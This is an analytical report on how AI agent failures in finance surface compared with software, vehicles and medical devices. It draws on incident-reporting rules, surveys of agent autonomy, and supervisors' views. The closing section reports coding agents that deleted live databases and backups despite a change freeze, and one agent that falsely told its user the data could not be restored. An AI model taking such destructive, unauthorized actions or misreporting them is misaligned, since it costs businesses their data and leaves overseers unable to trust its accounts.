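| A vendor changed the AI model without warning | External event: third-party failure |

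The bank may choose several of these categories, but no combination identifies an AI agent. To count such failures, the authorities would have to search text fields that firms fill in using many languages and that may not mention the agent. Their 2026 report includes no such count. Its only reference to AI is a remark that firms' cybersecurity must keep pace with highly capable AI tools. The first year of DORA reporting therefore doesn't show how many of the 3,383 incidents AI agents caused, if any.

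### What the public learns

DORA requires the authorities to publish aggregated, anonymous findings once a year. The results for 2025 came out on June 3, 2026. An incident from late January 2025 therefore took 16 months to appear in the published figures, and one from late December took five.

The authorities describe two events in detail: an outage of the central banks' TARGET payment services in February 2025 and the power cut in Spain and Portugal that April. Both were public knowledge on the day they happened. The authorities also mention two events in May that affected several firms and raised that month's total, but do not identify them.

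The supervisors have much better information than they publish. The European Commission (2025) requires firms to state when an incident occurred, when they detected it and how they discovered it, with 11 possible answers for the last question, including staff, clients, monitoring systems and attackers. The supervisors could use these entries to calculate the detection lag for each type of failure and the share of incidents that clients noticed first, but the 2026 report gives neither.

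Even the supervisors' files omit most near misses. Under DORA, a firm may voluntarily report a significant cyber threat that has not yet done harm, but there is no comparable form for reporting that a control blocked an AI agent's wrong payment.

### The delay before the clock starts

DORA's 24-hour deadline, like the 36-hour deadline for US banks, starts too late to speed up detection. The bank losses that Aldasoro and colleagues studied took much longer to discover in some regions than in others:

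| Region | Average days to discovery |
|---|---|
| North America | 146 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 163 |
| Africa | 194 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 236 |
| Western Europe | 403 |
| Eastern Europe | 486 |

For the average loss in Western Europe, a 24-hour reporting deadline would have affected one day of a 404-day delay. These figures end in 2017 and don't adjust for the mix of losses in each region, so they are weak evidence that European banks are slower today. But they suggest that faster reporting can remove only a small part of the delay for failures that are hard to notice.

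The incidents in the DORA statistics are probably much easier to detect than these losses. When a bank's app stops working, customers complain within minutes. An agent that closes the wrong money-laundering alerts causes no outage, and the bank may never notice. A low number of AI-related reports under DORA would therefore be weak evidence that such mistakes are rare, even if the reporting form had a category for them.

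### Silence in company filings

SEC filings are another possible source of information for investors, because publicly traded companies in the United States must use them to tell shareholders about important events and risks. The consultancy Oxford Economics looked for AI failures in these filings and in existing literature for its study *Measuring AI Incidents and Impacts in the US Financial Sector* (2026). Its partner was HCLTech, an IT company that sells AI services and so has a commercial interest in how banks manage AI risk.

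In *Mapping the unknown*, Alfi and Cone (2026) describe a software search of EDGAR, the SEC's database of company filings. According to HCLTech, the filings contained no explicit references to AI-related incidents. Companies mentioned the risks of AI increasingly often, but in generic terms that revealed little about how often anything went wrong. Alfi and Cone acknowledge that they have not yet tested their proposed AI incident classification system with people in the industry.

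A search for explicit references to failures of algorithms or models could easily have missed Wells Fargo's 2018 disclosure, which described a calculation error in a mortgage tool. Many failures are also too small for a large bank to disclose. A $5 million loss would matter a great deal to the managers responsible but hardly at all to investors in a bank that earns billions.

The search found nothing, which is good evidence that investors can't currently use filings to track AI failures. It is weak evidence about how many failures there were, because the search would also have found nothing if an industry had hundreds of failures and didn't disclose them.

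### Withheld cyberattacks

Researchers can study which incidents companies keep secret by looking at cyberattacks, because outsiders sometimes reveal an attack that a company has hidden. Cyberattacks are deliberate misuse, so they can't be used to estimate how often AI agents fail, but companies may have similar reasons to hide both. The accounting researchers Amir, Levi and Livne summarize their study in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018).

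The study covers 276 attacks on US public companies between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it or at the same time. In 47 cases the company knew about the attack for at least two days and said nothing until an outsider revealed it. The companies considered the remaining 86 attacks immaterial.

Companies tended to hide the worse attacks. In the month after the news came out, share prices fell by an average of 0.7 percent for disclosed attacks and 3.6 percent for withheld ones. The larger fall may partly reflect investors punishing companies for secrecy. But withheld attacks also scored higher on an index of severity based on the type and amount of stolen data, though the difference was small and only marginally significant.

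The researchers also estimated that managers disclose an attack only when investors already think there is about a 40 percent chance that they are hiding one. In the researchers' model, investors who hear nothing reduce the share price by the probability that the company is hiding an attack, times the average damage from hidden attacks. A manager discloses an attack if the damage is smaller than this reduction. The model assumes that the damage from disclosed attacks is spread evenly between zero and this cutoff, so the cutoff is twice the average damage from disclosed attacks, or 1.44 percent of the company's value. Dividing this by the average damage from hidden attacks, 3.56 percent, gives the 40 percent probability.

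Few investors suspect that a particular bank is hiding a failure by an AI agent, so in this model the bank would gain by keeping quiet. It may also be less likely to be found out. Hackers sometimes publish what they steal, and customers notice fraud on their cards, but people outside the bank may never learn that an agent closed the wrong alerts.

Many analysts follow large banks, and examiners visit them, which should make these banks more open about attacks than most companies. In the study, firms that withheld attacks had about 10 analysts following them on average, against 14 for firms that disclosed them. The SEC has also tightened its rules since the study. Since late 2023, a company must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material.

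The company still makes that decision, and how much discretion it has seems to affect managers' behavior. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade on news of a cyberattack before disclosing it when state law clearly required them to report. When disclosure depended more on their judgment, they were inclined to withhold the news and trade. This is a reason to prefer numerical thresholds like DORA's to a general duty to report whatever is material, although a firm can still underestimate its losses or the number of clients affected.

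### Automated vehicles

Other regulated sectors publish far more than finance does, so they are useful for testing whether reporting rules reveal failures before journalists or courts do. Robotaxis are especially relevant because they plan and act without a person approving each step.

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, ordered companies to report certain crashes involving two types of technology. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving under certain conditions. A Level 2 system steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to pay attention at all times. The company must report a crash if it was serious enough and the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it.

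NHTSA soon replaced the order with its *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), which took effect that August, and amended it again in 2023 and 2025. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the latest changes. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, up from one. Reports on less serious crashes of automated driving systems are due monthly, and companies no longer have to report some minor ones, such as when another car bumps into a robotaxi and causes less than $1,000 of damage. NHTSA also rejected a proposal to include near misses because it would have increased the burden on companies.

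The duty to report starts when the company receives any information about a crash, even unverified, including from a complaint, a lawsuit or a news story. A bank under DORA has more control, because it first decides whether an incident is major. NHTSA publishes the individual crash reports every month, with the company's name. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* lets a company request confidentiality for only three of the published fields: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating under the conditions it was designed for, and the description of the crash.

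These reports revealed many crashes that the press had not covered. The first data NHTSA published, in June 2022, included 392 crashes of cars with Level 2 systems over about ten months. Newspapers had reported some of the worst, but nobody outside the companies and the agency could have compiled the list. NHTSA says such reports have since informed numerous investigations.

The reports were less useful in the best-known case. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet, as Claims Journal (2024) reported. Cruise's report to NHTSA left out the dragging. Employees later provided a video that showed it, according to ArcaMax.

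Journalists covered the crash within a day, and Forbes reported the dragging on October 6, citing a local politician. Later that month California suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver. The company temporarily ceased all operations, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000, the Department of Justice announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

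In this case, the press was faster and more accurate than the mandatory report. The order still had some value because it let prosecutors charge the company with a crime for the omission. But the omission was discovered partly because the crash happened on a city street, where emergency crews and passersby could see it. If a bank left an embarrassing detail out of a confidential report, far fewer people would have seen what happened.

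### AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. This requirement is closer to mandatory near-miss reporting than anything in DORA or the vehicle order. The FDA publishes these reports, as well as recalls, in which a company corrects or removes a faulty product.

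In a 2025 study in JAMA Health Forum, Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched recalls with 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorized by November 2024. They found 182 recalls of 60 devices, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorization. Most of these devices analyze scans or other data for a clinician, so they are not AI agents, but their errors can be as hard for a patient to notice as a credit model's errors are for a borrower.

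Recall records have no field for AI, but researchers can identify recalls of AI-enabled devices by comparing the records with the FDA's public list of such devices. Financial supervisors could similarly match incident reports with each bank's inventory of AI agents, but the reports and inventories are confidential.

The recall notice is often the first public sign of faults like these, since a measurement error in a scanner's software rarely makes the news. Public reporting rules therefore seem to have exposed many failures of medical AI before the press or the courts did. But the study doesn't show how many faults companies failed to find or report.

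Some companies do not report even patient deaths. The Department of Justice's *Former ExThera Medical Corporation Executive Admits to Concealing Patient Deaths from FDA* concerns a blood filter that did not use AI. Doctors used the filter on cancer patients who had traveled to Antigua for treatment. The executive agreed to plead guilty to failing to file the required reports with intent to mislead the FDA.

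### Did the reports come first?

| | EU finance | US automated vehicles | US medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | Yearly totals | Individual crashes, monthly | Individual recalls and injury reports, at least monthly |
| Does it name the company? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can outsiders identify AI failures? | No | Yes, for automated driving | Yes, by matching devices with a public list |
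| Did reports beat the press? | No known case for AI | Often for minor crashes, not for Cruise | Probably for most recalls |

All three sectors require incident reports, but only the vehicle and device rules let outsiders study individual failures. This difference has more to do with whether reports are published than with how strict the deadlines are, since European banks must report a major incident within 24 hours while carmakers have five days. In the visibility model, DORA makes disclosure to the supervisor more likely but barely changes the chance of disclosure to the public.

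A European or American regulator could therefore make finance an earlier source of warnings without requiring new reports from banks. It could publish short, anonymous descriptions of individual incidents every month and mark those that involved an AI agent. Banks would object that readers could guess which bank was involved. That is true of a large outage, but less so of an agent's mistake that affected a few thousand accounts, because many banks could have made it.

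### Why more reports can mean better detection

Even if regulators published such reports, forecasters would have to interpret the counts carefully. Suppose AI agents at one bank cause 100 serious failures a year and the bank detects 30 of them, while agents at a second bank cause 50 and that bank detects 45. If both banks report every failure they detect, the second bank files 50% more reports even though its agents cause half as many failures.

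Vehicle crash counts depend partly on how manufacturers learn of crashes. Some cars send detailed data to the manufacturer right after a crash, while other manufacturers may not hear of one unless the owner contacts them. NHTSA warns that a company with better data may report more crashes for that reason alone. Teslas were involved in 273 of the 392 Level 2 driver-assistance crashes in the agency's first data release, but this didn't show that Tesla's system was the most dangerous, because Tesla had many such cars on the road and they transmitted unusually good data.

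Reporting rules also affect the counts. NHTSA now expects about 5,400 reports a year on crashes of automated driving systems and 3,700 on crashes of Level 2 systems, even though Level 2 systems are in millions of cars and automated driving systems in far fewer. One reason is that companies must report many automated-vehicle crashes that caused only property damage. The higher threshold for minor crashes since 2025 will have reduced the number of reports without improving safety. In the European figures, the count for data and reporting services was unusually high, partly because one firm applied the criteria differently for a long period.

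Incident counts are also hard to interpret without a measure of exposure, and neither system provides a good one. Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA calls its order an "early-warning mechanism" and says it wasn't designed for comparing companies. DORA's figure of 0.18 incidents per firm gives a small insurance broker the same weight as an international bank.

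Small banks in the same group often share systems, so a single failure can produce dozens of major incident reports, according to the European Supervisory Authorities. This helps explain banks' high rate. Banks and payment companies had also been reporting major incidents under an earlier law since 2018, so they had more practice than insurers or fund managers.

Recent figures are usually too low because some failures haven't been discovered yet. For this reason, Aldasoro and colleagues used data only through the end of 2017, although they had records into 2019. They also divided the losses by the banks' income because the number of banks sharing data had grown. Without these steps, a forecaster might have thought the problem was shrinking when recent records were just incomplete, or getting worse when more banks were just sharing data.

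Some patterns can help distinguish better detection from worse safety. If detection is improving, firms should discover failures sooner after they start, and should find a larger share of incidents themselves instead of hearing about them from clients. Reports of minor failures should also rise faster than reports of severe ones, which are harder to miss. If severe failures increase faster than the agents' workload, safety is probably getting worse.

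Comparing mandatory reports with a second, independent list of failures gives a rough estimate of how many went unreported. Suppose a regulator receives reports of 80 failures, customer complaints reveal 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The reports include 30 of the 50 failures in the complaints, or 60 percent. If they include the same share of all failures, the true total is about 80 divided by 0.6, or 133. This estimate is too low if conspicuous failures are more likely to appear on both lists, as they probably are.

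NHTSA already does a simpler version of this check by comparing companies' reports with police reports, news stories and complaints. A bank supervisor could use complaints to check for wrong refunds and frozen accounts. But the supervisor would have almost no independent source for finding money-laundering alerts that an agent wrongly closed, because the only customers who know about the mistake are the criminals who benefited from it.

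## How much autonomy financial firms give AI, and what supervisors expect

Incident counts are hard to interpret without a measure of exposure, and nobody publishes one for finance. Surveys are a rough substitute, because they cover whether firms use AI agents and how much the agents may do without approval.

### The UK regulators' survey

The most detailed survey is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which the Bank ran with the FCA and released on October 26. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies responded, but only 105 completed the full version, which included the detailed questions about agents.

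Of the firms that responded, 86 percent used AI of any kind, up from 75 percent in 2024 and 58 percent in 2022, although the regulators caution that the respondents and the scope of the survey changed. A government survey found that 32 percent of all UK businesses used AI (Ingham, 2026, *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*). The government's sample probably includes many more small businesses, but finance is clearly not slow to adopt AI in general.

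Among the 105 firms, 80 percent had deployed agents and another 14 percent planned to do so within a year. A firm could report more than one level of autonomy.

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support employees' decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act alone in some cases and ask for approval in others | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% |

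News coverage has mostly contrasted the 80 percent with the 2 percent, but neither is a good measure of exposure. The 80 percent is too high because it includes tools that only advise employees and take no consequential action. The 2 percent is too low because it leaves out agents that act within predefined rules, even if nobody approves each action. For example, an agent allowed to send any refund under £50 could send 10,000 a month without individual approval, which would be a lot of exposure. The 46 percent of firms in the second row could therefore account for most of the actions, depending on what their agents do.

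Most of those agents probably do fairly harmless work. The most common types were general productivity agents and coding agents. Only 16 percent of firms used agents to communicate automatically with customers, rising to 34 percent when plans for the coming year are included. No more than 9 percent used or planned to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. The first failures at these firms are therefore more likely to involve deleted files and faulty code than wrong payments, and software companies will have had many chances to suffer the same failures first.

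Large trading firms seem equally cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and the investment firms Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI make trading decisions on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report.

The 2 percent figure represents two of the 105 firms that responded. Even if those firms were a random sample of UK finance, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 percent. They were not a random sample, and the regulators present the results as evidence about the participating firms only.

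The share of firms with broadly autonomous agents is also a poor guide to the share of actions those agents take. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that the ten firms with the most AI systems had 43 percent of all the systems in the survey, while almost half of firms had ten or fewer. If one of the two firms with broadly autonomous agents is a big bank, it could have more exposure than the other 104 combined, but if both are small start-ups, the sector's exposure from such agents is negligible. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) presents the 2024 results only in anonymous, grouped form, so outsiders cannot tell which kind of firm gives AI the most freedom.

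The 2024 survey also produced a figure of 2 percent, but comparing the two figures doesn't show whether autonomy has grown since then. The 2024 figure is the share of AI use cases with fully autonomous decisions, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024), whereas the new one is a share of firms. The older figure also covered every kind of AI, presumably including simple fraud filters that block card payments without human approval.

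Some direct evidence suggests that compliance keeps exposure low. The Bank of England and the FCA held discussions with firms in late 2025, and the Bank's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) identified cautious risk departments and traditional model validation methods as causes of slow deployment. Firms have an interest in telling regulators that the rules hold them back, but the summary does describe the mechanism that the case for finance as a lagging indicator requires.

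### Why other surveys seem to find more autonomy

Two international surveys give a different impression. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes computer security, reported in *The State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services 2026* (2026) that 62 percent of financial organizations had deployed agents and that 93 percent of those granted them "some form of autonomy". The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, published *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) in April. It found that over half of firms were experimenting with agents and about 21 percent had moved beyond pilot projects, according to *An eye on AI in financial services*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon.

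| | Bank of England and FCA | CCAF | Cloud Security Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | October 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Who answered | 105 regulated UK firms | Financial firms worldwide | 340 IT and security professionals worldwide |
| Who was behind it | The firms' own regulators | A university | An industry group, with a vendor's commission |
| Firms with agents | 80% | Over half, including experiments | 62% |
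| Firms whose agents have conditional or greater autonomy | 22 to 24% | No comparable figure | About 24% |

The last row removes most of the apparent conflict between 2 percent and 93 percent. The Alliance's 93 percent includes even the lowest level of autonomy. Only 38 percent of the organizations with agents gave them "conditional or high" autonomy. Since 62 percent of organizations had agents, that is about 24 percent of all organizations. In the UK survey, 22 percent of firms reported conditional autonomy and 2 percent broad autonomy, so between 22 and 24 percent reported at least one of the two, depending on the overlap. The match could be partly chance, since the two surveys may define conditional autonomy differently, but they provide no real evidence that financial firms elsewhere give AI far more autonomy than UK firms do.

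The two surveys also have opposite biases, which makes their agreement at about 24 percent a little more convincing. Anjuna, which sells software for controlling AI agents, commissioned the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, according to the Alliance's press release *Financial Services Industry Shifts from AI Adoption to Governance* (2026). Such a vendor benefits from a report that autonomy is spreading faster than control. The UK firms were answering the regulators who supervise them, so they had strong reason to appear careful.

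The surveys differ on what the agents are used for. Customer service was a leading use in the Alliance's survey, at 63 percent according to Cybersecurity Dive, while only 16 percent of the UK firms had agents that communicated with customers automatically. The Alliance's category may include agents that help an employee answer a customer. The Alliance also surveyed individual IT and security workers, who may not know whether their employer requires a manager to approve each message.

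The Cambridge results are the hardest to interpret. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that more than half of the industry respondents spent less than $100,000 a year on AI, yet described their use of generative and agentic AI as highly mature. At that budget, an agent is probably a feature of a product the firm already buys. Burges Salmon thinks the 21 percent beyond the pilot stage are mostly fintechs (financial technology companies), whose specialized agents carry out narrow, repetitive tasks. If so, large banks make up little of that 21 percent, although they have most of the customers.

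### The comparison with software

No one has surveyed software companies with the same questions. The closest available comparison is *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) by Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. Anthropic analyzed 998,481 tool calls that its business customers' agents made in late 2025 and early 2026, rather than surveying firms. A tool call is a single step, such as running code or sending a message.

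Software engineering accounted for nearly 50 percent of the calls. Finance, like sales and customer service, accounted for a few percent at most. If finance's share was 3 percent, agents made about 17 calls in software engineering for every one in finance, close to the ratio of 20 in the earlier hypothetical comparison of the two sectors.

However, few tool calls are consequential. Anthropic judged only 0.8 percent irreversible, and many of the rest presumably just read a file or ran a test. Coding tasks also involve long series of small steps, so counting tool calls exaggerates the importance of coding. Anthropic published no breakdown of irreversible actions by sector, but suppose, as a made-up example, that 0.5 percent of tool calls in software engineering can't be undone, compared with 5 percent in finance, where more of them move money. Out of a million tool calls across all sectors,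 software engineering would then produce 2,500 irreversible actions and finance 1,500, and the gap between them would shrink from a factor of 17 to less than 2.

The categories describe tasks, not employers, so the finance category omits some AI use by banks and includes some activity unrelated to them. A bank's coding agent counts under software engineering, and coding agents are among the most common types in UK finance. Within the finance category, one group of tool calls with unusually high autonomy came from agents trading cryptocurrency for profit, and Anthropic could not tell whether those trades were real or simulated. The data also come only from Anthropic, whose model Claude is especially popular with programmers.

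Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, its own coding agent, suggest that programmers give agents considerable freedom. New users let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they are still supervising it. But they have moved from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in, which allows more failures to happen before anyone reacts. Only two of the 105 UK firms reported broad autonomy for any agent. A share of firms can't be compared directly with a share of sessions, but broad autonomy appears to be more common among programmers.

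A survey of 1,754 business and government leaders by the consultancy EY and Oxford Economics shows a similar difference. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 41 percent said their organizations let agents make or approve material business decisions. "Material" is vague, and EY advises companies on AI controls, but 41 percent is still well above the 9 percent or less of UK financial firms that expect to use agents for trades, payments or decisions about customers.

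Together, these sources support the view that lightly governed sectors have much more exposure than finance, but they don't show whether it is twice as much or 20 times as much. The difference in raw activity may have grown since Anthropic's count. Later research by Anthropic found that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025.

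### Dependence on vendors

Financial firms increasingly buy the AI they rely on most. In the UK survey, outside suppliers provided 39 percent of all AI systems, up from 33 percent in 2024 and 17 percent in 2022. Wraight reports that among systems that firms rated highly material to their business, the share from outside suppliers rose from 35 to 53 percent in two years.

Highly material systems fell from 16 percent of all reported systems to about 7 percent over the same period, even though their number rose slowly. The total must therefore have more than doubled, as firms added many minor tools. More than half of the highly material systems now come from third parties.

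In the survey, only 24 percent of firms said they had deep knowledge of the AI they bought, compared with 77 percent for the AI they built, and 81 percent relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. Fifty-four percent said that applying model risk management to vendors' models was a governance difficulty. Validators can't check a model's design if the vendor won't reveal it, and test results may mean little after the vendor replaces the model.

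Relying on shared AI vendors weakens the claim that finance detects failures especially well. A bank may notice that its agent has begun to misread documents, but only the vendor can see that the same thing is happening to 50 other customers, some of them software companies. Unless a contract or law requires the vendor to tell banks and their supervisors about the pattern, each bank may treat the problem as an isolated error.

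Shared suppliers also make it more likely that many firms will fail at once. The three largest providers accounted for 79 percent of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. Wraight quotes Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, warning that one provider's failure could spread through the whole system because so many firms use the same suppliers. Dependence on vendors may therefore obscure small failures but make the biggest ones public immediately, since a failure that widespread would be hard to hide.

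The UK has begun to supervise some suppliers directly. The Treasury designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as "critical third parties", and regulators were due to start overseeing them on July 13, 2026. All four provide cloud computing, and banks can use many AI models through them, but no company that mainly develops AI models is on the list. Forty percent of firms said their dependence on critical third parties was already a high or severe concern, and 63 percent expected it to be one within one to three years.

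### Agents that no survey counts

A survey can only count the agents that its respondents know about. An employee might connect an agent to a work email account without telling anyone, or a vendor might add one to accounting software in a routine update. Even a bank with a cautious written policy may not have approved these agents or listed them in an inventory.

Unrecorded agents seem to be common across industries. TechIntelPro's *Cloud Security Alliance Survey* (2026) reports that 82 percent of organizations had unknown agents in their IT systems and 65 percent had experienced an incident involving an agent in the past 12 months. The Cloud Security Alliance release lists a press contact for Token Security, another vendor with a commercial interest. The true share of organizations with unknown agents could be higher, because respondents could count only the agents they later discovered.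 The share among banks could be lower, because banks restrict what employees may install, but the survey doesn't report their results separately.

In the Alliance's financial survey, 20 percent of respondents knew of an AI-related security incident at their organization, and another 21 percent weren't sure whether there had been one. If there had been one at all of those organizations too, the share would be 41 percent. Security incidents may include attacks, so these figures don't measure how often agents fail by accident. But this much uncertainty is surprising in a sector with a reputation for good record-keeping.

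According to DIGIT, 94 percent of the UK firms had firmwide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews of their systems. A firm that doesn't monitor an agent after launch will learn about many of the agent's mistakes from customers, if at all. The invented example's assumption that finance detects 95 percent of harmful failures currently looks too optimistic for agents.

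Other industries may be worse. In the EY survey, only 6 percent of leaders said their organizations could monitor most or all of their agents, detect failures and recover from them. Finance could therefore have better records than other industries without having good ones. No survey settles this, because respondents report which controls exist, not how many failures the controls catch. A supervisor could measure that by planting known errors in an agent's work at several banks and counting how many the staff find.

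### What supervisors require

Supervisors have mostly responded with principles. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, proposed 12 "sound practices" for adopting AI in June 2026 and took comments until July 22. The practices cover how a firm governs AI overall and how it develops and deploys a system, with case studies from real institutions. The FSB describes them as a menu that firms "could apply", so a bank can ignore some of them without breaking a rule. The FSB also asked for comments on whether it had struck the right balance between the risks of AI in general and those of newer types such as agents.

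The UK applies existing rules to agents. In December 2025 the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, told Reuters that agents brought new risks mainly because they can act "at pace". In The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), she said the FCA would rely on its rules that hold senior managers responsible and require firms to look after customers' interests. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), from November 23, adds expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer agents in financial services. In the United States, where the April guidance on model risk does not cover agents, supervisors are asking more questions. Anand and colleagues report that the Federal Reserve and two other regulators have asked banks whether they use Chinese AI models, use agents for cyber defense and can control increasingly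 autonomous systems.

Through these questions, supervisors could learn of failures long before the public does. This may have happened already. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* said that the FCA had detected industry-wide failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial companies. These failings may be missing policies or weak tests rather than accidents. But if the lawyers are right, the FCA found a widespread problem before any bank's AI had caused a well-known disaster, as one would expect if finance is a leading indicator for its supervisors.

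### What supervisors and executives fear

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), from November 26, says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to align and control AI agents, both individually and in groups. The Bank concludes that cyber and operational risks have become a more prominent threat to financial stability. The report's summary does not attribute these incidents to banks, and the best-known incidents of 2026 happened at technology companies. If the Bank meant those, it was updating its view of risks to finance using evidence from another sector.

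The Bank is also concerned about how agents at different firms might affect one another. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined the possibility of many agents responding to similar information, which might amplify price swings and make it harder to trade or raise cash. The market could fail even if each agent works as intended. At most 9 percent of UK firms expect to let agents trade within a year, so the warning is mainly about future markets.

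Some people in the industry worry about trouble sooner. A senior executive at a large European bank told Reuters in October that they were worried about potentially major damage to banking and financial markets within six months, or by about mid-April 2027. Anand and colleagues do not name the executive or report a probability, and it is unclear what would count as "major". An executive might reasonably worry about an event with a 5 percent chance, so if no such damage occurs by mid-April, that would not show the worry was mistaken.

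Much of the concern is about attacks rather than mistakes by banks' own agents. In the UK survey, 57 percent of firms said the risk of criminals exploiting AI-related cyber threats on a large scale was high or severe at present, and 80 percent said it would be over the next one to three years. Forecasters who treat all expert concern about AI in finance as a prediction of autonomous failures will therefore expect too many.

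Supervisors have an advantage as forecasters because they can read confidential reports that nobody else sees. But they also have a reason to overwarn, since the public will blame a central bank that failed to warn of a crisis and soon forget a warning that came to nothing. Their agreement that the risk is rising therefore deserves some weight, but how strongly they word their warnings deserves less.

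### How well have forecasters done?

Nobody appears to have scored a published forecast of an AI-caused financial incident against the outcome. The nearest evidence is a forecast of how many financial firms would use AI agents, which seems to have been too low.

In December 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that 40 percent of financial firms would be using agents by the end of 2026, according to The Star. The share in the UK survey was already 80 percent in October. The comparison is loose, because Gartner meant firms in general and may have defined agents more strictly. One missed forecast also doesn't establish a pattern, but it is a reason to doubt predictions that assume slow adoption in finance.

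Even an accurate forecast of adoption may not predict the number of incidents, because newer agents may be more reliable. If exposure in finance tripled while the failure rate fell by two thirds, the number of failures would stay the same.

Forecasts of incidents in finance are also hard to score, because confirmation may come after the forecast's deadline. Suppose a forecaster had predicted that a UK bank would make a large trading error in 2022 and that a regulator would confirm it by the end of 2023. Citigroup's error happened in May 2022, but regulators published their findings two years later, so the forecast would have counted as wrong. A later deadline wouldn't help with failures that never become public.

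Forecasts of exposure are easier to check. The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed firms in 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026. If they keep to two-year intervals and repeat the question, anyone who predicts today how many firms will give agents broad autonomy could check that prediction in 2028.

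## Agent failures on the public record, 2025 and 2026

By December 2026, enough AI agents had failed publicly to show which sectors' failures came to light first. The best-known cases at software companies date from July 2025. A year later, the public learned that agents under test at AI companies had broken into other organizations' systems. Cases at banks followed in October 2026, and most involved agents that customers had let into their accounts.

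### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an AI agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite a freeze on all changes. Lemkin was posting about the experiment on social media as it happened, so the public heard about the deletion soon after he did. Replit's chief executive replied on X that this should never be possible, and announced an automatic separation between development and live databases and a planning-only mode for the agent.

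The agent's account of the failure was unreliable. It correctly wrote that it had run unauthorized commands, but it also wrote that Lemkin couldn't restore the data, and he then restored it by hand. Investigators at a bank who asked an agent to explain its mistake would face the same problem and would need to check its answer against the logs.

PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, suffered a similar failure in 2026. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, dates it to April 24. A Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment when it deleted PocketOS's live database and its backups. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI news. The company that hosted the data later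 helped recover it.

Tom's Hardware reported in *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, warned others on social media about the "systemic failures" of the companies involved. Neither Crane nor Lemkin had to tell a regulator, but both could blame a vendor, and publicity put pressure on that vendor to fix the problem. A bank whose agent deleted customer records would have less to gain from a public complaint, because its customers would mostly blame the bank.

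### A disputed outage at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, was down for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported on the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire's account of that report, they said engineers had let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

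Amazon disputes the cause, blaming user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and arguing that the same thing could have happened with any tool or with a manual change. It says the outage affected only a service for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. After later outages on its shopping site, the company said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, and it again blamed user error for that one.

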